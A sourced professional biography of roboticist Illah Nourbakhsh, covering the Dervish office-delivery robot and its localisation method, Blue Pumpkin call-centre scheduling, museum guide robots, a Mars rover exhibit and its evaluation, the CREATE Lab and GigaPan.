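# Illah Nourbakhsh: a professional biography

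## Stanford and the problem of robots that do not know where they are

Illah Reza Nourbakhsh (born 1970) is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh. He earned his bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate in computer science at Stanford University, finishing the doctorate in 1996, and joined Carnegie Mellon in 1997. In 2004, the year NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers landed, he went on leave to lead the Robotics Group at NASA Ames Research Center in California's Silicon Valley. He founded the CREATE Lab (Community Robotics, Education and Technology Empowerment), which develops technology with schools and neighbourhoods, and is executive director of the Center for Shared Prosperity, which opened at Carnegie Mellon in 2021. His Carnegie Mellon staff profile, *Illah Nourbakhsh*, also lists Blue Pumpkin, a software company he helped to found in the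 1990s.

### The thesis problem

At Stanford, Nourbakhsh belonged to the Logic Group, as did the computer scientist Michael Genesereth. Academic Tree's *Illah Nourbakhsh*, an entry in a database of who trained whom, lists Genesereth as his doctoral adviser. The two taught CS 224, a robot programming laboratory, together for four years. Nourbakhsh also worked on protein structure and software reuse. According to Remake Learning's *Illah Nourbakhsh*, he noticed how many of his fellow students were putting technology to military use.

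His main subject was planning with incomplete information, when a robot does not know for certain where it is or what surrounds it. Such planning takes more computation because the robot has to allow for several possible situations and for everything its sensors might report along the way, whereas a robot with full knowledge needs only one sequence of actions that leads to the goal. *Time-Saving Tips for Problem-Solving with Incomplete Information* (Genesereth and Nourbakhsh, 1993) presents pruning rules that reduce this computation. If the only aim is to reach the goal, a planner can skip one branch of its search when another branch leaves it at least as well informed.

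In his thesis, Nourbakhsh took a different approach to saving effort, in which the robot plans a little, acts, and plans again when its sensors contradict the plan. He called this interleaving planning and execution. Kluwer Academic Publishers published the work in November 1996 as *Interleaving Planning and Execution for Autonomous Robots*, though some catalogues give 1997, the copyright year. The publisher's summary describes control architectures that are provably sound, complete and optimal. In planning, those words ordinarily mean that any plan found will work, that the planner finds one whenever one exists, and that no better one is available. The book then discusses real robots, the best known of which is Dervish.

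### Dervish

Nourbakhsh built Dervish with two other Stanford students, Rob Powers and Stan Birchfield, and entered it in the 1994 robot competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Seattle. More than 15 robots took part in the competition and its exhibition, according to *The 1994 AAAI Robot Competition and Exhibition* (Simmons, 1995). Dervish won the Office Delivery event, in which a robot had to leave a room, find its way through artificial hallways to another room, and go in. The event tested autonomy, a robot's ability to carry out a task by its own sensing and decisions, without step-by-step remote control.

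The robot was originally a Nomad 100, a commercial machine with a flat ring of 16 sonars. A flat ring misses whatever lies above or below it, so the robot could trip over a low object or drive its top into a table. The students rearranged the sonars so that five pointed forward, two of them close to the floor to detect objects as small as a paper cup. Other clusters faced 45 degrees to the left and right, and two sonars near the base pointed upward to detect ledges and tabletops. Another pair on each side measured the distance to the hallway walls, and none faced backward. One onboard Apple PowerBook ran all the reasoning software, written in Lisp, and a second handled only speech and singing.

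The organisers gave each team a topological map, which shows how places connect but not the distances between them. Some of the connections on the map were false, because a door might be closed. Dervish's program divided this map into numbered nodes, where a hallway or door opens off the corridor, and the stretches between them. Position 2 is a node, and position 2-3 is the stretch of corridor between nodes 2 and 3.

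As the robot drove, it looked for features in the walls on either side. It classified a steady recess of about four inches as a closed door. It treated a run of much longer distance readings as an opening, and used the width to distinguish an open door from a hallway. Each detection produced a pair of results, one for the left and one for the right, and one of the two could be "nothing".

Because the sensors were often wrong, the program kept a set of all the robot's possible positions, called the state set, with a weight for how likely each one was. Whenever a new pair of readings arrived, the program replaced each position with every position the robot could have reached since the last pair, and computed new weights. The weights depended on how reliable the sensors were, which the students recorded in a table they called the certainty matrix. These are the values for Stanford's computer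 science building. Each column is a real feature, each row is a sensor reading, and each entry is the chance of getting that reading from that feature.

| Reading | Wall | Closed door | Open door | Open hallway | Foyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Closed door | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Open door | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Open hallway | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

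The robot missed a closed door 40 percent of the time but almost never missed an open hallway. The students made a new matrix by experiment for each building and estimated how likely any given door was to be closed. They found that the method did not depend on exact values.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot is driving east along a corridor. Node 2 has an open hallway on the left and a door on the right. Node 3 has a door on the left and plain wall on the right. Node 4 has a hallway on both sides. Any door has a 0.6 chance of being closed. The state set holds position 1-2 with weight 1.0 and position 2-3 with weight 0.2. Only the relative sizes matter, so the weights need not add up to 1. The sensors now detect an open hallway on the left and an open door on the right. Where is the robot?

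If it was at 1-2, the obvious answer is that it has just reached node 2. The chance of reading the left hallway correctly is 0.90. The door on the right must be open, which has a chance of 0.4, and the robot must recognise it as open, which has a chance of 0.90. A closed door contributes nothing, since the matrix gives a zero chance of taking a closed door for an open one. The weight of position 2 is therefore

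1.0 × 0.90 × (0.4 × 0.90) = 0.324.

If the robot was at 2-3, it cannot be at node 3 or on the stretch 3-4. Both have plain wall on the right, and the matrix gives a zero chance of reading wall as an open door. That leaves node 4, which requires two mistakes. First, the robot passed node 3 without detecting anything. It missed the door on the left, closed or open, with a chance of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26, and it correctly reported nothing on the right with a chance of 0.70. Together that makes 0.182. Then, at node 4, it read the left hallway correctly (0.90) but took the right hallway for an open door (0.10), which makes 0.09. The weight is

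0.2 × 0.182 × 0.09 = 0.003276.

The robot could also have reached node 4 by starting at 1-2 and missing both node 2 and node 3. Missing node 2 means overlooking an open hallway (0.001) as well as a door (0.26), so this route adds only about 0.000004. Position 2 ends up with 0.324 and position 4 with 0.00328, a ratio of roughly 99 to 1.

The sum treats the robot as certain to detect nothing between two nodes, although the matrix gives a plain wall only a 0.70 chance of producing no reading. In *Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a draft textbook chapter that repeats the example, Siegwart and Nourbakhsh call this a simplifying approximation. Using 0.70 for each wall of the stretch 3-4 would roughly halve the weight of position 4 but would not change the order of the positions.

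The program kept a position that was 99 times less likely than its rival because the robot might really be there. If the robot was at node 4, the features it passed next would fit the map beyond node 4 but not node 3, and after one or more correct readings the true position would become the most likely. The program could not have recovered this way if it had deleted position 4. In practice, Dervish was often wrong by a node or two as it went down a hallway. This rarely mattered, because driving forward was usually right from either position, and Dervish detected open hallways reliably enough to correct the error at the next intersection.

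### When to replan

For planning, the program assumed that the robot was at the most likely position in the state set. It found one path to the goal, and the robot followed it as long as the most likely position stayed on the path, even if the robot had missed some features it should have seen. When that position was no longer on the path, or an obstacle blocked the hallway, the program made a new plan.

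Dervish had to do this more than once in the final run in Seattle. It passed the near door of the target room without detecting it, then sensed a hallway that the map showed opposite that door. It backed up, searched for an opening, found none and concluded that the door was closed. It planned a new route to the far door, met a barricade, and replanned through another hallway. It overshot the far door slightly, then reversed and went in, becoming the only robot to complete that trial.

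The program normally acted on the most likely position, but before going through a door it also checked the second most likely, because entering the wrong room would end the run in failure. If the two were nearly as probable, the robot drove on to the end of the hallway to collect more evidence and then came back.

The standard alternative was a conditional plan, which specifies in advance an action for every possible series of sensor readings. The students rejected it because it required too much search. With *a* possible actions, *p* possible readings and a plan of *k* steps, a planner that assumes one position searches on the order of *a*^*k* states, while a conditional planner searches on the order of (*a* × *p*)^*k*. Dervish had 4 actions and 15 possible pairs of readings. For a ten-step plan, the first planner would search about a million states (4^10) and the conditional planner about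 600,000 trillion (60^10).

Other roboticists avoided this explosion by dropping planning and controlling the robot from its current sensor readings. The students criticized purely reactive control less, and they used some of it themselves when Dervish followed the wall to get out of its first room. But the contest required the robot to reach a particular room, and a robot that only reacts can wander a building safely without ever getting there.

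### What the method could not do

Acting on an assumption is dangerous when a mistake cannot be undone. In a building with staircases, for example, a robot that was wrong about its position might fall down one. The students suggested steering the path planner away from dangerous regions, but they considered this only a partial solution. They also usually could not guarantee a limit on how far the robot would travel before it reached its goal, though they pointed out that with real sensors a full conditional plan usually cannot guarantee that the robot will reach the goal either.

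The state set also omitted useful information about distances and about which doors the robot had already found closed. The program allowed for uncertainty about the robot's position but not about its other assumptions, so Dervish could not detect errors in the map, the door widths or the certainty matrix. Sonar was also a weak sense, and the students planned a successor that would navigate by vision and fetch books from the campus bookstore.

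The evidence that Dervish worked comes from the contest and the builders' own runs in three Stanford buildings, which housed the psychology, history and computer science departments. This is good evidence that the approach could cope with real offices, but it is not a measured success rate. All four settings were also indoor hallways that met at right angles or nearly so.

### The textbook

Dervish was later used in teaching. With Roland Siegwart, a roboticist in Switzerland, Nourbakhsh wrote *Introduction to Autonomous Mobile Robots*, which MIT Press published in 2004. The second edition (2011) added Davide Scaramuzza as an author and runs to 453 pages. It covers how a mobile robot moves, the geometry of its motion, and how it senses, works out where it is, and plans a route. Much of the 2011 text concerns cameras and robots that build their own maps.

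Dervish is the first of two case studies in the draft chapter on localisation, the problem of working out where a robot is. Siegwart and Nourbakhsh present it as an example of Markov localisation, in which a robot keeps a probability for every position on its map and updates them all from its latest movement and sensor readings. Dervish did this only approximately. To save computation, it never rescaled these values to add up to 1, so Siegwart and Nourbakhsh call them likelihoods instead of probabilities.

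The other case study is Rhino, a robot with 24 sonars and two laser rangefinders. Rhino used a grid map and tracked its position in steps of 15 centimetres and one degree. Dervish could only place itself at a node or between two nodes, which is too coarse for some jobs, but it needed far less sensing. The chapter overstates this contrast when it describes Dervish as having no encoders, the devices that measure how far wheels have turned. In 1995 its builders had described using encoders to measure the width of openings. A later passage in the chapter is more accurate, stating that Dervish ignored its encoders when updating its position on the map.

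Teachers have used the book in several countries. A 2012 course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used slides by Siegwart and Nourbakhsh, *Autonomous Mobile Robots, Chapter 1*, and followed the book's chapter order. Estivill-Castro (2016), in *Robots for People*, named the second edition as the course textbook. A robotics course at Toronto Metropolitan University has used the first edition. Notes from Stanford's Autonomous Systems Laboratory cite the second edition in their introduction to localisation. These examples are too few to establish how widely the book is used, but they show that it has been in use for at least a decade.

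On his faculty page, Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Illah Nourbakhsh*, Nourbakhsh has since explained that he cares about navigation because it is a prerequisite for many forms of social interaction between robots and the people who share their space. That concern has little to do with offices, and it led him to museum robots.

### Blue Pumpkin Software

Nourbakhsh was also a founder and the chief scientist of Blue Pumpkin Software, a company in Sunnyvale, California, that sold scheduling programs to call centres. Its chief executive dated the founding to "around 1997" in The Wall Street Transcript's *Doron Aspitz* (2003), but Zonebourse's *Doron Aspitz*, an entry on a financial website, gives 1996 and names only Aspitz and Ofer Matan as founders. Globes' *Witness Systems buys Blue Pumpkin for $75m* (2004) names Nourbakhsh as a third founder, which agrees with his Carnegie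 Mellon profile.

The company's problem was to decide who should work when. A call centre forecasts its calls for each quarter of an hour and sets a target, such as answering 80 percent of them within 30 seconds. The schedule has to meet that target without leaving paid staff idle, comply with labour law, include breaks and days off and, where possible, fit employees' preferences. *Staff Scheduling for Inbound Call and Customer Contact Centers* (Fukunaga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2002), which lists Nourbakhsh last of six authors, described how the company's program, Director, produced these schedules.

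When every employee can take every call, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the number of people needed. The formula fails once skills differ. A team might have one employee who handles sales, one who handles technical support and one who can do both. If a support call goes to the third employee while the first is busy, the next sales caller has to wait, even though the support specialist is free. The number of people needed then depends on the order of the calls and how the system routes them.

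Director therefore searched for a good schedule by trial and improvement. It scored a complete schedule, giving legal and company rules more weight than preferences and service targets. It then tried other arrangements of a small group of shifts and scored the result again. Searching all the shifts at once worked only for small and fairly simple cases. On a desktop computer of the time, a week's schedule for 150 employees took less than five minutes, and one for 1,000 employees with mixed skills took 30 to 60 minutes.

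By 2002 more than 800 centres were using the software to schedule over 110,000 people. Fukunaga and colleagues also reported large savings. Timberline Software had expected to need 138 support specialists in 2000, and an analysis with Director reduced that figure to as few as 107. All six authors listed Blue Pumpkin as their affiliation, and the case studies compare customers before and after without a comparison group, so the adoption figures are more informative than the percentages saved. The company had also found a gap in the market. A former Blue Pumpkin employee recalled in an article from INFORMS, the American operations research society, that two dominant suppliers sold expensive systems to large call centres, while more than 90 percent of the market had no scheduling software.

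Witness Systems, which made software for recording and monitoring calls, agreed to buy Blue Pumpkin in a contract dated 16 December 2004 (Law Insider, *Merger Agreement and Plan of Reorganization*, 2005). Connolly reported on 25 January 2005 that the sale was complete (*Witness Systems completes Blue Pumpkin acquisition*, 2005). Witness paid about $75 million, made up of $40 million in cash and, according to Speech Technology's *Witness Systems Completes Acquisition of Blue Pumpkin*, 2.1 million Witness shares.

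## Carnegie Mellon, NASA Ames and robots that teach the public

In January 1998, the year after he joined Carnegie Mellon, Nourbakhsh and others began building a robot to guide visitors around the dinosaur hall of the Carnegie Museum of Natural History in Pittsburgh. It started work that May and stayed for almost four years. During this period his research gradually turned from navigation towards human-robot interaction, the study and design of how people and robots communicate and work together. The publication list *Illah R. Nourbakhsh* includes papers on map building as late as 2003, alongside papers from 2000 onward on drama, expressiveness and museum visitors.

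### The museum guides

The idea for the robot came from Jay Apt, a former astronaut who directed the museum, and Red Whittaker, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon. *An Affective Mobile Robot Educator with a Full-time Job* (Nourbakhsh, Bobenage and colleagues, 1999) calls it Sage, but museum visitors knew it as Chips. The museum's educators and exhibit staff helped create its tours and personality.

Gangewere wrote in *A Robot Guide to Dinosaur Hall*, an article in the museum's magazine, that no other museum in the world had such a guide, although Rhino, the other robot in Nourbakhsh's textbook chapter, also gave tours at a museum in Bonn at about that time. Rhino ran for several days, while Chips ran for years. A new company, Mobot, then developed the technology further. Three more robots followed, two of them museum guides. Nourbakhsh described the series in a paper in *Robots in Exhibitions*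 (2002), the proceedings of a workshop in Lausanne, and again in *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003).

| Robot | Workplace | Started | Distance travelled | How it involved visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Dinosaur Hall | May 1998 | Over 500 km | Played video clips of about two minutes along its route |
| Sweetlips | Hall of North American Wildlife, same museum | May 1999 | Over 185 km | Let visitors help choose the theme of the tour |
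| Joe Historybot | Heinz History Center, Pittsburgh | July 1999 | Over 162 km | Answered questions and asked its own, as in a game |

Safety came first because the robots weighed hundreds of pounds and worked unsupervised among children. Chips had 48 sonar sensors, along with infrared and touch sensors around its lower half, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Sage*. The program for avoiding collisions was very simple. It repeatedly chose a direction of travel from the latest sonar readings, within a limit on how far the robot could stray from its route. Because it kept no map of obstacles and no memory of earlier readings, the engineers could easily see why the robot had done something. Sonar is inaccurate at close range, so a robot that came too near a wall sometimes got stuck. This happened less than once a week, and Nourbakhsh thought it an acceptable trade-off for cautious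 movement. The engineers hardly changed this code from one robot to the next, though they redesigned almost everything else.

Navigation was easier for the museum robots than it had been for Dervish, because the engineers restricted each one to permitted routes and gave it landmarks to look for. Chips used a colour camera to find brightly coloured paper markers at the ends of three of its four hallways, and estimated the distance between them from its wheel rotations. To cope with the changing daylight from large windows at the Heinz History Center, Joe could track several landmarks at once and search again for any it had lost.

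The robots also recharged themselves, using a marker beside the electrical outlet to line up to within 1.5 millimetres and plug in. If a robot's battery voltage did not rise, it backed out into the hallway and tried again. The second attempt usually worked even though the program was the same, because small differences in position and lighting changed the result. The engineers handled many other faults the same way, by having the robot check the result of each task, reset the device if the task had failed, and try once more. If that did not help, the robot sent a message to a pager.

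With these methods, the robots ran for an average of three to nine days between failures, so they were autonomous in their daily work but still needed a person every week or so. After the first two years, they could detect nearly all their own failures, so staff did not have to watch for unnoticed breakdowns.

### Holding a visitor's attention

A moving robot drew people in, and it was more effective if it turned to face a visitor and said hello. Long presentations drove visitors away, and Nourbakhsh found that short answers mixed with questions worked best to keep them there. Crowds often gathered and the halls were noisy, so the robots needed captions and pictures as well as speech.

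Chips and Sweetlips had elaborate programs that changed their moods over the course of a day. These were largely wasted, since a visitor who stayed ten minutes could not notice a change that took hours. Joe had only simple reactions. If someone stood in its way for too long, it blurted out: "This isn't the Parkway and you're not PennDOT!" (PennDOT is Pennsylvania's transportation department.)

Two outside evaluators, Roehrig and Stockdale, tested whether Chips taught visitors anything by questioning them before and after its tours. The share of adults who correctly answered whether all dinosaurs lived at the same time rose from 50 to 92 percent, and the share who correctly answered whether all the bones in the hall were real rose from 36 to 52 percent. Scores improved on all six questions that Nourbakhsh reported. This is good evidence that visitors picked up facts during the tour, although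 they may have listened for the answers because they had already heard the questions, and Nourbakhsh does not give the number of visitors in his summary.

The evaluators also compared Chips with the museum's human guides. Forty percent of visitors stayed with a human guide for at least half an hour, compared with 4 percent for Chips. But Chips's tour lasted only 15 minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Futuristic Docent in Dinosaur Hall*, so the share who stayed half an hour is a poor measure of its appeal. Visitors preferred the robot's pace but found the human guides much easier to hear.

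All the robots were out of service by April 2002. Apt had retired, and no other museum executive championed them. Running them cost the museum more than $10,000 a year, mostly for labour and batteries. Mobot's system sold for $200,000, which only a handful of museums could afford, so the company needed years to build up sales. After the dot-com crash, it could not raise enough money to last that long. The staff had also grown used to the robots. Nourbakhsh wrote that by then removing one was "only a logistical relief", and that only a robot whose behaviour changed every day could have avoided this.

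### Socially interactive robots

Later in 2002 Nourbakhsh completed a survey of the wider field with the roboticist Terrence Fong and Kerstin Dautenhahn, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire. They published it in a journal as *A survey of socially interactive robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2003). A longer technical report with the same title (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) also reviews applications.

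They defined socially interactive robots as robots for which social interaction plays a key role, as distinct from remote-controlled machines. The survey focuses on robots that interact with people as peers and show some human social characteristics, such as expressing or perceiving emotion, holding a conversation, using gaze and gesture, forming relationships or having a distinct personality.

For the broader category of social robots, the survey uses four classes from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal:

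- Socially evocative robots rely on people's tendency to see human qualities in things they care for.
- Social interface robots use human-like signals, such as speech and gesture, with little social understanding behind them.
- Socially receptive robots are passive but can learn from people, for example by imitation.
- Sociable robots seek people out to satisfy internal aims of their own.

Fong and his co-authors added three more classes. A socially situated robot perceives its social surroundings, reacts to them and can tell people from objects. A socially embedded robot also interacts with people and has some awareness of conventions such as taking turns. A socially intelligent robot has deep models of human thought and social skill. The classes overlap, but Chips, with its scripted greetings, fits most easily among the social interfaces.

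The survey divides robot designs mainly into biologically inspired and functional ones. Designers of biologically inspired robots try to make the machine's internal workings reproduce the social behaviour of living creatures. Breazeal's robot Kismet, for instance, drew heavily on the social development of infants. Designers of functional robots want the machine to appear socially competent, whatever happens inside it. That can be enough when encounters are short. The survey uses the museum guides as an example of functional design improved through repeated testing.

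Fong and colleagues wrote that most of this work was based on the assumption that people prefer to interact with machines as they do with one another. Visitors' behavior around Nourbakhsh's own museum robots only partly supported this. Visitors often stepped aside for a robot and answered it politely. But once they became curious about how it worked, they stood in its path to see what it would do, or pressed its emergency stop button.

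### The year at NASA Ames

Nourbakhsh worked on the design of autonomous spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) before his leave at NASA Ames. The leave lasted for the 2004 calendar year, according to an author's note in *The Personal Exploration Rover* (Nourbakhsh, Hamner and colleagues, 2006). The note lists his title as Robotics Group lead but doesn't describe his duties. According to a NASA description captured in 2009, the group's researchers worked on computer vision, human-robot interaction, 3D visualisation and robot software, and tested rovers in the field.

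His year there coincided with the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER), Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. JPL managed the mission and operated the rovers, while Ames contributed scientists and software. NASA named three Ames researchers as co-investigators to help direct the rovers' daily work, and Nourbakhsh was not one of them.

The robotics group mainly provided services and data products to the mission's scientists. Ames supplied 3D tools that helped the scientists understand the terrain and plan where to explore next, according to Route Fifty's *3-D tools help Mars rovers get real* (2004). Each rover carried its cameras in pairs, and software can calculate the shape of the ground from the differences between the two views. Much of the preparation must have come before Nourbakhsh's leave, since the scientists needed the tools as soon as the rovers landed.

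In *An Analysis of the Intelligent Robotics Group's Experience with the Mars Exploration Rover Mission*, Stubbs and Nourbakhsh (2004) analysed thirteen interviews about the group's part in the mission. Team members described the importance of talking face to face and the difficulty of working with mission managers and scientists. Nourbakhsh was leading the group at the time, so the paper is an inside account.

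### A Mars rover for museums

His other link with the mission was the Personal Exploration Rover (PER), a small museum robot modelled on the MER. It was the third stage of Carnegie Mellon's Personal Rover Project, which developed robots and teaching materials for learning outside the classroom, for example in museums. The exhibit aimed to show that rovers are tools for doing science and to help visitors appreciate robot autonomy.

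The PER avoided several weaknesses of the museum guides. It was 36 centimetres high and cheap enough that the team built 20. Its battery lasted about ten hours. The only parts that needed repeated repair were ordinary hobby motors, which museum staff could replace themselves. The designers put a camera and an infrared distance sensor on a moving head, instead of using a curved mirror to let the robot see all around it at once, so that visitors could see where it was looking.

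A mission went as follows:

1. The visitor pressed a button at a kiosk, and the rover took a 360-degree picture of a yard built to resemble Mars.
2. The visitor clicked on a rock in the picture, which gave the rover a direction.
3. On an overhead map, the visitor marked the positions of the rover and the rock, which gave it a distance.
4. The rover turned and drove that distance, moving its head from side to side to check for obstacles.
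5. It then scanned for the rock, lined itself up and drove to within a few centimetres.
6. It shone ultraviolet light on the rock. Some rocks had fluorescent paint on them to stand for signs of life.
7. The rover sent back a picture, and the visitor decided whether it showed life.

The rover might therefore find the rock even if the visitor's directions were slightly wrong, which was the exhibit's best demonstration of autonomy. Early trials had shown that people easily lost track of which way the rover was facing, so each yard had a sun painted on one wall, and the sun also appeared in the picture and on the map.

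The exhibit opened between 29 December 2003 and 24 January 2004 at five sites: the Smithsonian National Air and Space Museum in Washington, its Udvar-Hazy Center at Dulles Airport, the Exploratorium in San Francisco, the National Science Center in Augusta, Georgia, and the visitor centre at NASA Ames. NASA Ames and Intel paid for the project, and Intel also supplied the main computer board. In January 2004 Carnegie Mellon described a NASA education grant of $150,000 a year for four years. In an April article, the university gave the same total, $600,000, but credited it to NASA and Intel together.

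Computer logs from the Exploratorium and NASA Ames recorded 26,200 missions by mid-April 2004. Visitors designed and sent 98 percent of them successfully, and 52.7 percent ended with the rover at a rock. In another 23.1 percent, the rover met an obstacle far from where the rock should have been, and in 18.1 percent it reached the wall of the yard. Robot errors ended only 3.4 percent, so most of the misses probably came from visitors misjudging direction or distance. Nourbakhsh and colleagues wrote that virtually all users completed a mission successfully, which can only mean that the users planned and sent one.

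Users spent about four minutes on the exhibit, compared with a typical 1.4 minutes at interactive science exhibits. Observers at the Exploratorium and the Air and Space Museum found that 71 percent of the girls present operated the rover, compared with 61 percent of the boys. However, the children who used the exhibit included 85 boys and only 28 girls.

### What 43 families took from it

To study learning, the researchers filmed 29 families at the Exploratorium and 14 at the National Air and Space Museum, each with a child aged 4 to 14. One child in each family wore a microphone and answered questions afterwards. The researchers then noted which topics each family discussed.

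| Topic | Exploratorium | Smithsonian |
|---|---|---|
| The Mars mission | 55% | 93% |
| Comparing the PER with the MER | 24% | 79% |
| Communicating with robots | 45% | 72% |
| Working together with robots | 86% | 93% |
| Rover design | 34% | 93% |
| Rover activities | 45% | 100% |
| Rover autonomy | 52% | 93% |

All the differences except those for communicating and working together were statistically significant. They arose mainly because a museum guide stood beside the kiosk at the Smithsonian, while Exploratorium families mostly used the exhibit on their own. The researchers counted the guide as part of each group. Parents raised most of the topics about as often at both museums, and the additional talk came from the guides. Children at the Smithsonian therefore heard more about these subjects, but the figures don't show that they understood them better.

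Guides discussed autonomy as a general idea more often than parents did. Of parents' remarks about autonomy, 86 percent concerned something the rover was doing at that moment, compared with 59 percent of guides' remarks. Parents could also spot a particular child's confusion. One mother at the Exploratorium asked her four-year-old to tell the rover to go, meaning that he should press the button. He leaned over the yard and shouted "Go!" at it, so she explained that he had communicated with it through the computer.

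In the interviews, the researchers gave a child one point for each statement that showed an understanding of the rover's autonomy and subtracted one for each statement that people controlled it remotely. For the PER, 41 percent of children at the Exploratorium and 46 percent at the Smithsonian had a positive total. For the real Mars rovers, the figures were 31 and 54 percent. Neither difference between the museums was significant, though with only 13 usable interviews from the Smithsonian, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

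The scoring also made autonomy and human control look more opposed than they are. One boy lost a point for suggesting that people probably told the Mars rovers how far to turn and drive. The real rovers had autonomous abilities of varying complexity, as Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues at JPL described. Even the PER relied on a person to give it a direction and distance.

The study's most serious limitation is that nobody interviewed the children before they used the exhibit. Almost all of them knew about the Mars mission afterwards, but the rovers were in the news, and some children must have known about it already. Others may have arrived with a good understanding of autonomy, or picked it up from a parent in the queue. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledged that without a pre-test they could not make strong causal claims about learning. They had better evidence for their narrower conclusion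 that the exhibit prompted families to talk about robots and Mars, because the cameras recorded those conversations.

The team also studied the museum employees who worked with the PER for weeks or months. In *Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Bernstein and colleagues (2005) looked for factors that might shape how a person's idea of a robot changes over time. They identified people's experience of the robot's successes and failures, as distinct from their understanding of its abilities, and the ways they attributed human qualities to it.

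## The CREATE Lab and technology directed by communities

In the CREATE Lab, Nourbakhsh and his colleagues tried to let the people who would use a technology also decide what it was for. Visitors could send the PER to a rock, but engineers had decided the rover's purpose.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's profile *Carnegie Mellon's CREATE Lab* (2020) dates the lab's founding to 2000. The lab may have taken its present name later, because Carnegie Mellon's 2007 announcement of GigaPan, the lab's best-known camera system, and NASA's 2008 article about GigaPan both credit the Global Connection Project and do not mention a CREATE Lab. Randy Sargent and Anne Wright, who had worked with Nourbakhsh at NASA Ames, joined as lead researchers in 2009.

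The lab appears to have grown out of the Toy Robots Initiative, which the university now lists as an inactive project. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Toy Robots Initiative*, the initiative aimed to interest the public in robotics, teach engineering and science, fund research with money from commercial sources, and make robots cheaper through mass production. Two of its former staff, Carl DiSalvo and Brian Dunlavey, also appear as authors in the CREATE Lab's *Key Publications*.

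One of the lab's aims is technology fluency, which the CMU Robotics Institute defines as the confidence to create or adapt technology in pursuit of individual and collective goals. By this definition, a child is fluent when she builds a robot to make a point of her own, not when she can only operate one.

The other main idea is community citizen science, in which residents choose the problem and help collect and use the data. *When Human-Computer Interaction Meets Community Citizen Science* (Hsu and Nourbakhsh, 2019) contrasts it with projects such as Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers classify galaxies to answer astronomers' questions. Its example of community citizen science is Woburn, Massachusetts, where residents recruited epidemiologists to investigate whether contaminated wells had caused a cluster of childhood leukaemia. The lab also wants to avoid a common kind of engineering project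 in which researchers arrive in a neighbourhood, decide what it needs and build whatever interests them. "We're providing tools to help people find their own solution," Ryan Hoffman, a project manager at the lab, told the Carnegie Corporation.

Hsu and Nourbakhsh want researchers to ask whether a system is influential, not just whether it is easy to use. They concede that influence is extremely hard to prove, since the news or social media may also change residents' attitudes. A randomised trial would require withholding information about pollution from some of the people affected by it, and their neighbours would probably tell them anyway. Comparing two towns could also mislead, since each has its own politics.

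### The refusal of defence money

The lab does not accept defence funding. Nourbakhsh told the Pittsburgh radio station KDKA that he wanted to build robots he would want people to use, not "a really advanced interesting killing machine that we hope nobody ever has to use". According to CBS News' *CMU Robotics Professor Warns Of Growing Technology*, he respects colleagues whose defence projects improve people's lives, but he objects on moral grounds to working on anything lethal himself.

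Nourbakhsh has concerns about military-funded robots even when their purpose is peaceful. When DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was running a contest for disaster-response robots, he acknowledged that they might do good but pointed out that a robot able to drive a car and operate a jackhammer could also handle an AK-47. Connecticut Public's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame* (2014) describes him as one of the few academic roboticists who had taken no military funding.

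The acknowledgements in two of his papers are consistent with the rule. The papers on Smell Pittsburgh and RISE, two of the lab's air-quality projects, both acknowledge the Heinz Endowments, a Pittsburgh foundation, and the RISE paper also acknowledges the chipmaker NVIDIA. Neither names a defence agency. But these two papers cannot confirm the claim about his whole career, because his publication list spans more than twenty years and local foundations are natural funders for work on local air.

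Remake Learning's profile traces the direction of Nourbakhsh's career to his fellow students' military work at Stanford. This is a plausible origin for the funding rule, but the profile does not mention the rule.

### GigaPan

Porter writes in a Carnegie Mellon article that when Nourbakhsh arrived at NASA Ames in 2004, he asked the members of his new group what they would do if they could do anything. Sargent, who had helped develop the technology for sending back pictures from the Mars rovers, wanted to make the same kind of panorama on Earth. He and Nourbakhsh then tinkered with spare parts until they had GigaPan.

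In 2005 they created the Global Connection Project, a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon, NASA, Google and National Geographic that used images to help people understand other cultures. Sargent built the prototype camera mount, then designed a version for manufacture with Rich LeGrand of Charmed Labs in Austin, Texas. Carnegie Mellon University's *Introducing the Gigapan Camera* announced the system in 2007.

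GigaPan has three parts: a robotic mount, stitching software and a website. The photographer attaches an ordinary digital camera to the mount and marks the upper-left and lower-right corners of the scene. The mount then turns and tilts the camera in small steps, taking enough pictures to cover the scene. Because the mount positions every shot precisely, the software can arrange the pictures in a grid and join them into a single image. On the website, a viewer can zoom in from a whole temple in Kathmandu to a monk hanging prayer flags on its roof.

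A gigapixel image has a billion pixels. Capturing one with the four-megapixel cameras standard at the time took at least 250 photographs, and more in practice because neighbouring shots have to overlap. Taking them by hand would be tedious and error-prone. With the mount, taking 500 pictures was no more trouble than taking four, as long as the camera had enough memory.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Cornell University designed the Mars rovers' panoramic camera and its mast. NASA (2008) states that this technology inspired Sargent and Nourbakhsh to create GigaPan, which is often wrongly described as a device built for the rovers. The software is a closer connection, since it came from an image-processing library developed at NASA Ames.

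The Global Connection Project added new aerial and satellite photographs to Google Earth after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and the Kashmir earthquake, all in 2005. Government workers and members of the public used the photographs to see which areas needed help, and the project won a Tech Museum award in 2006. The Carnegie Corporation credits GigaPan with this relief work, but the CMU Robotics Institute's *Global Connection Project* describes the Google Earth images and GigaPan as separate applications.

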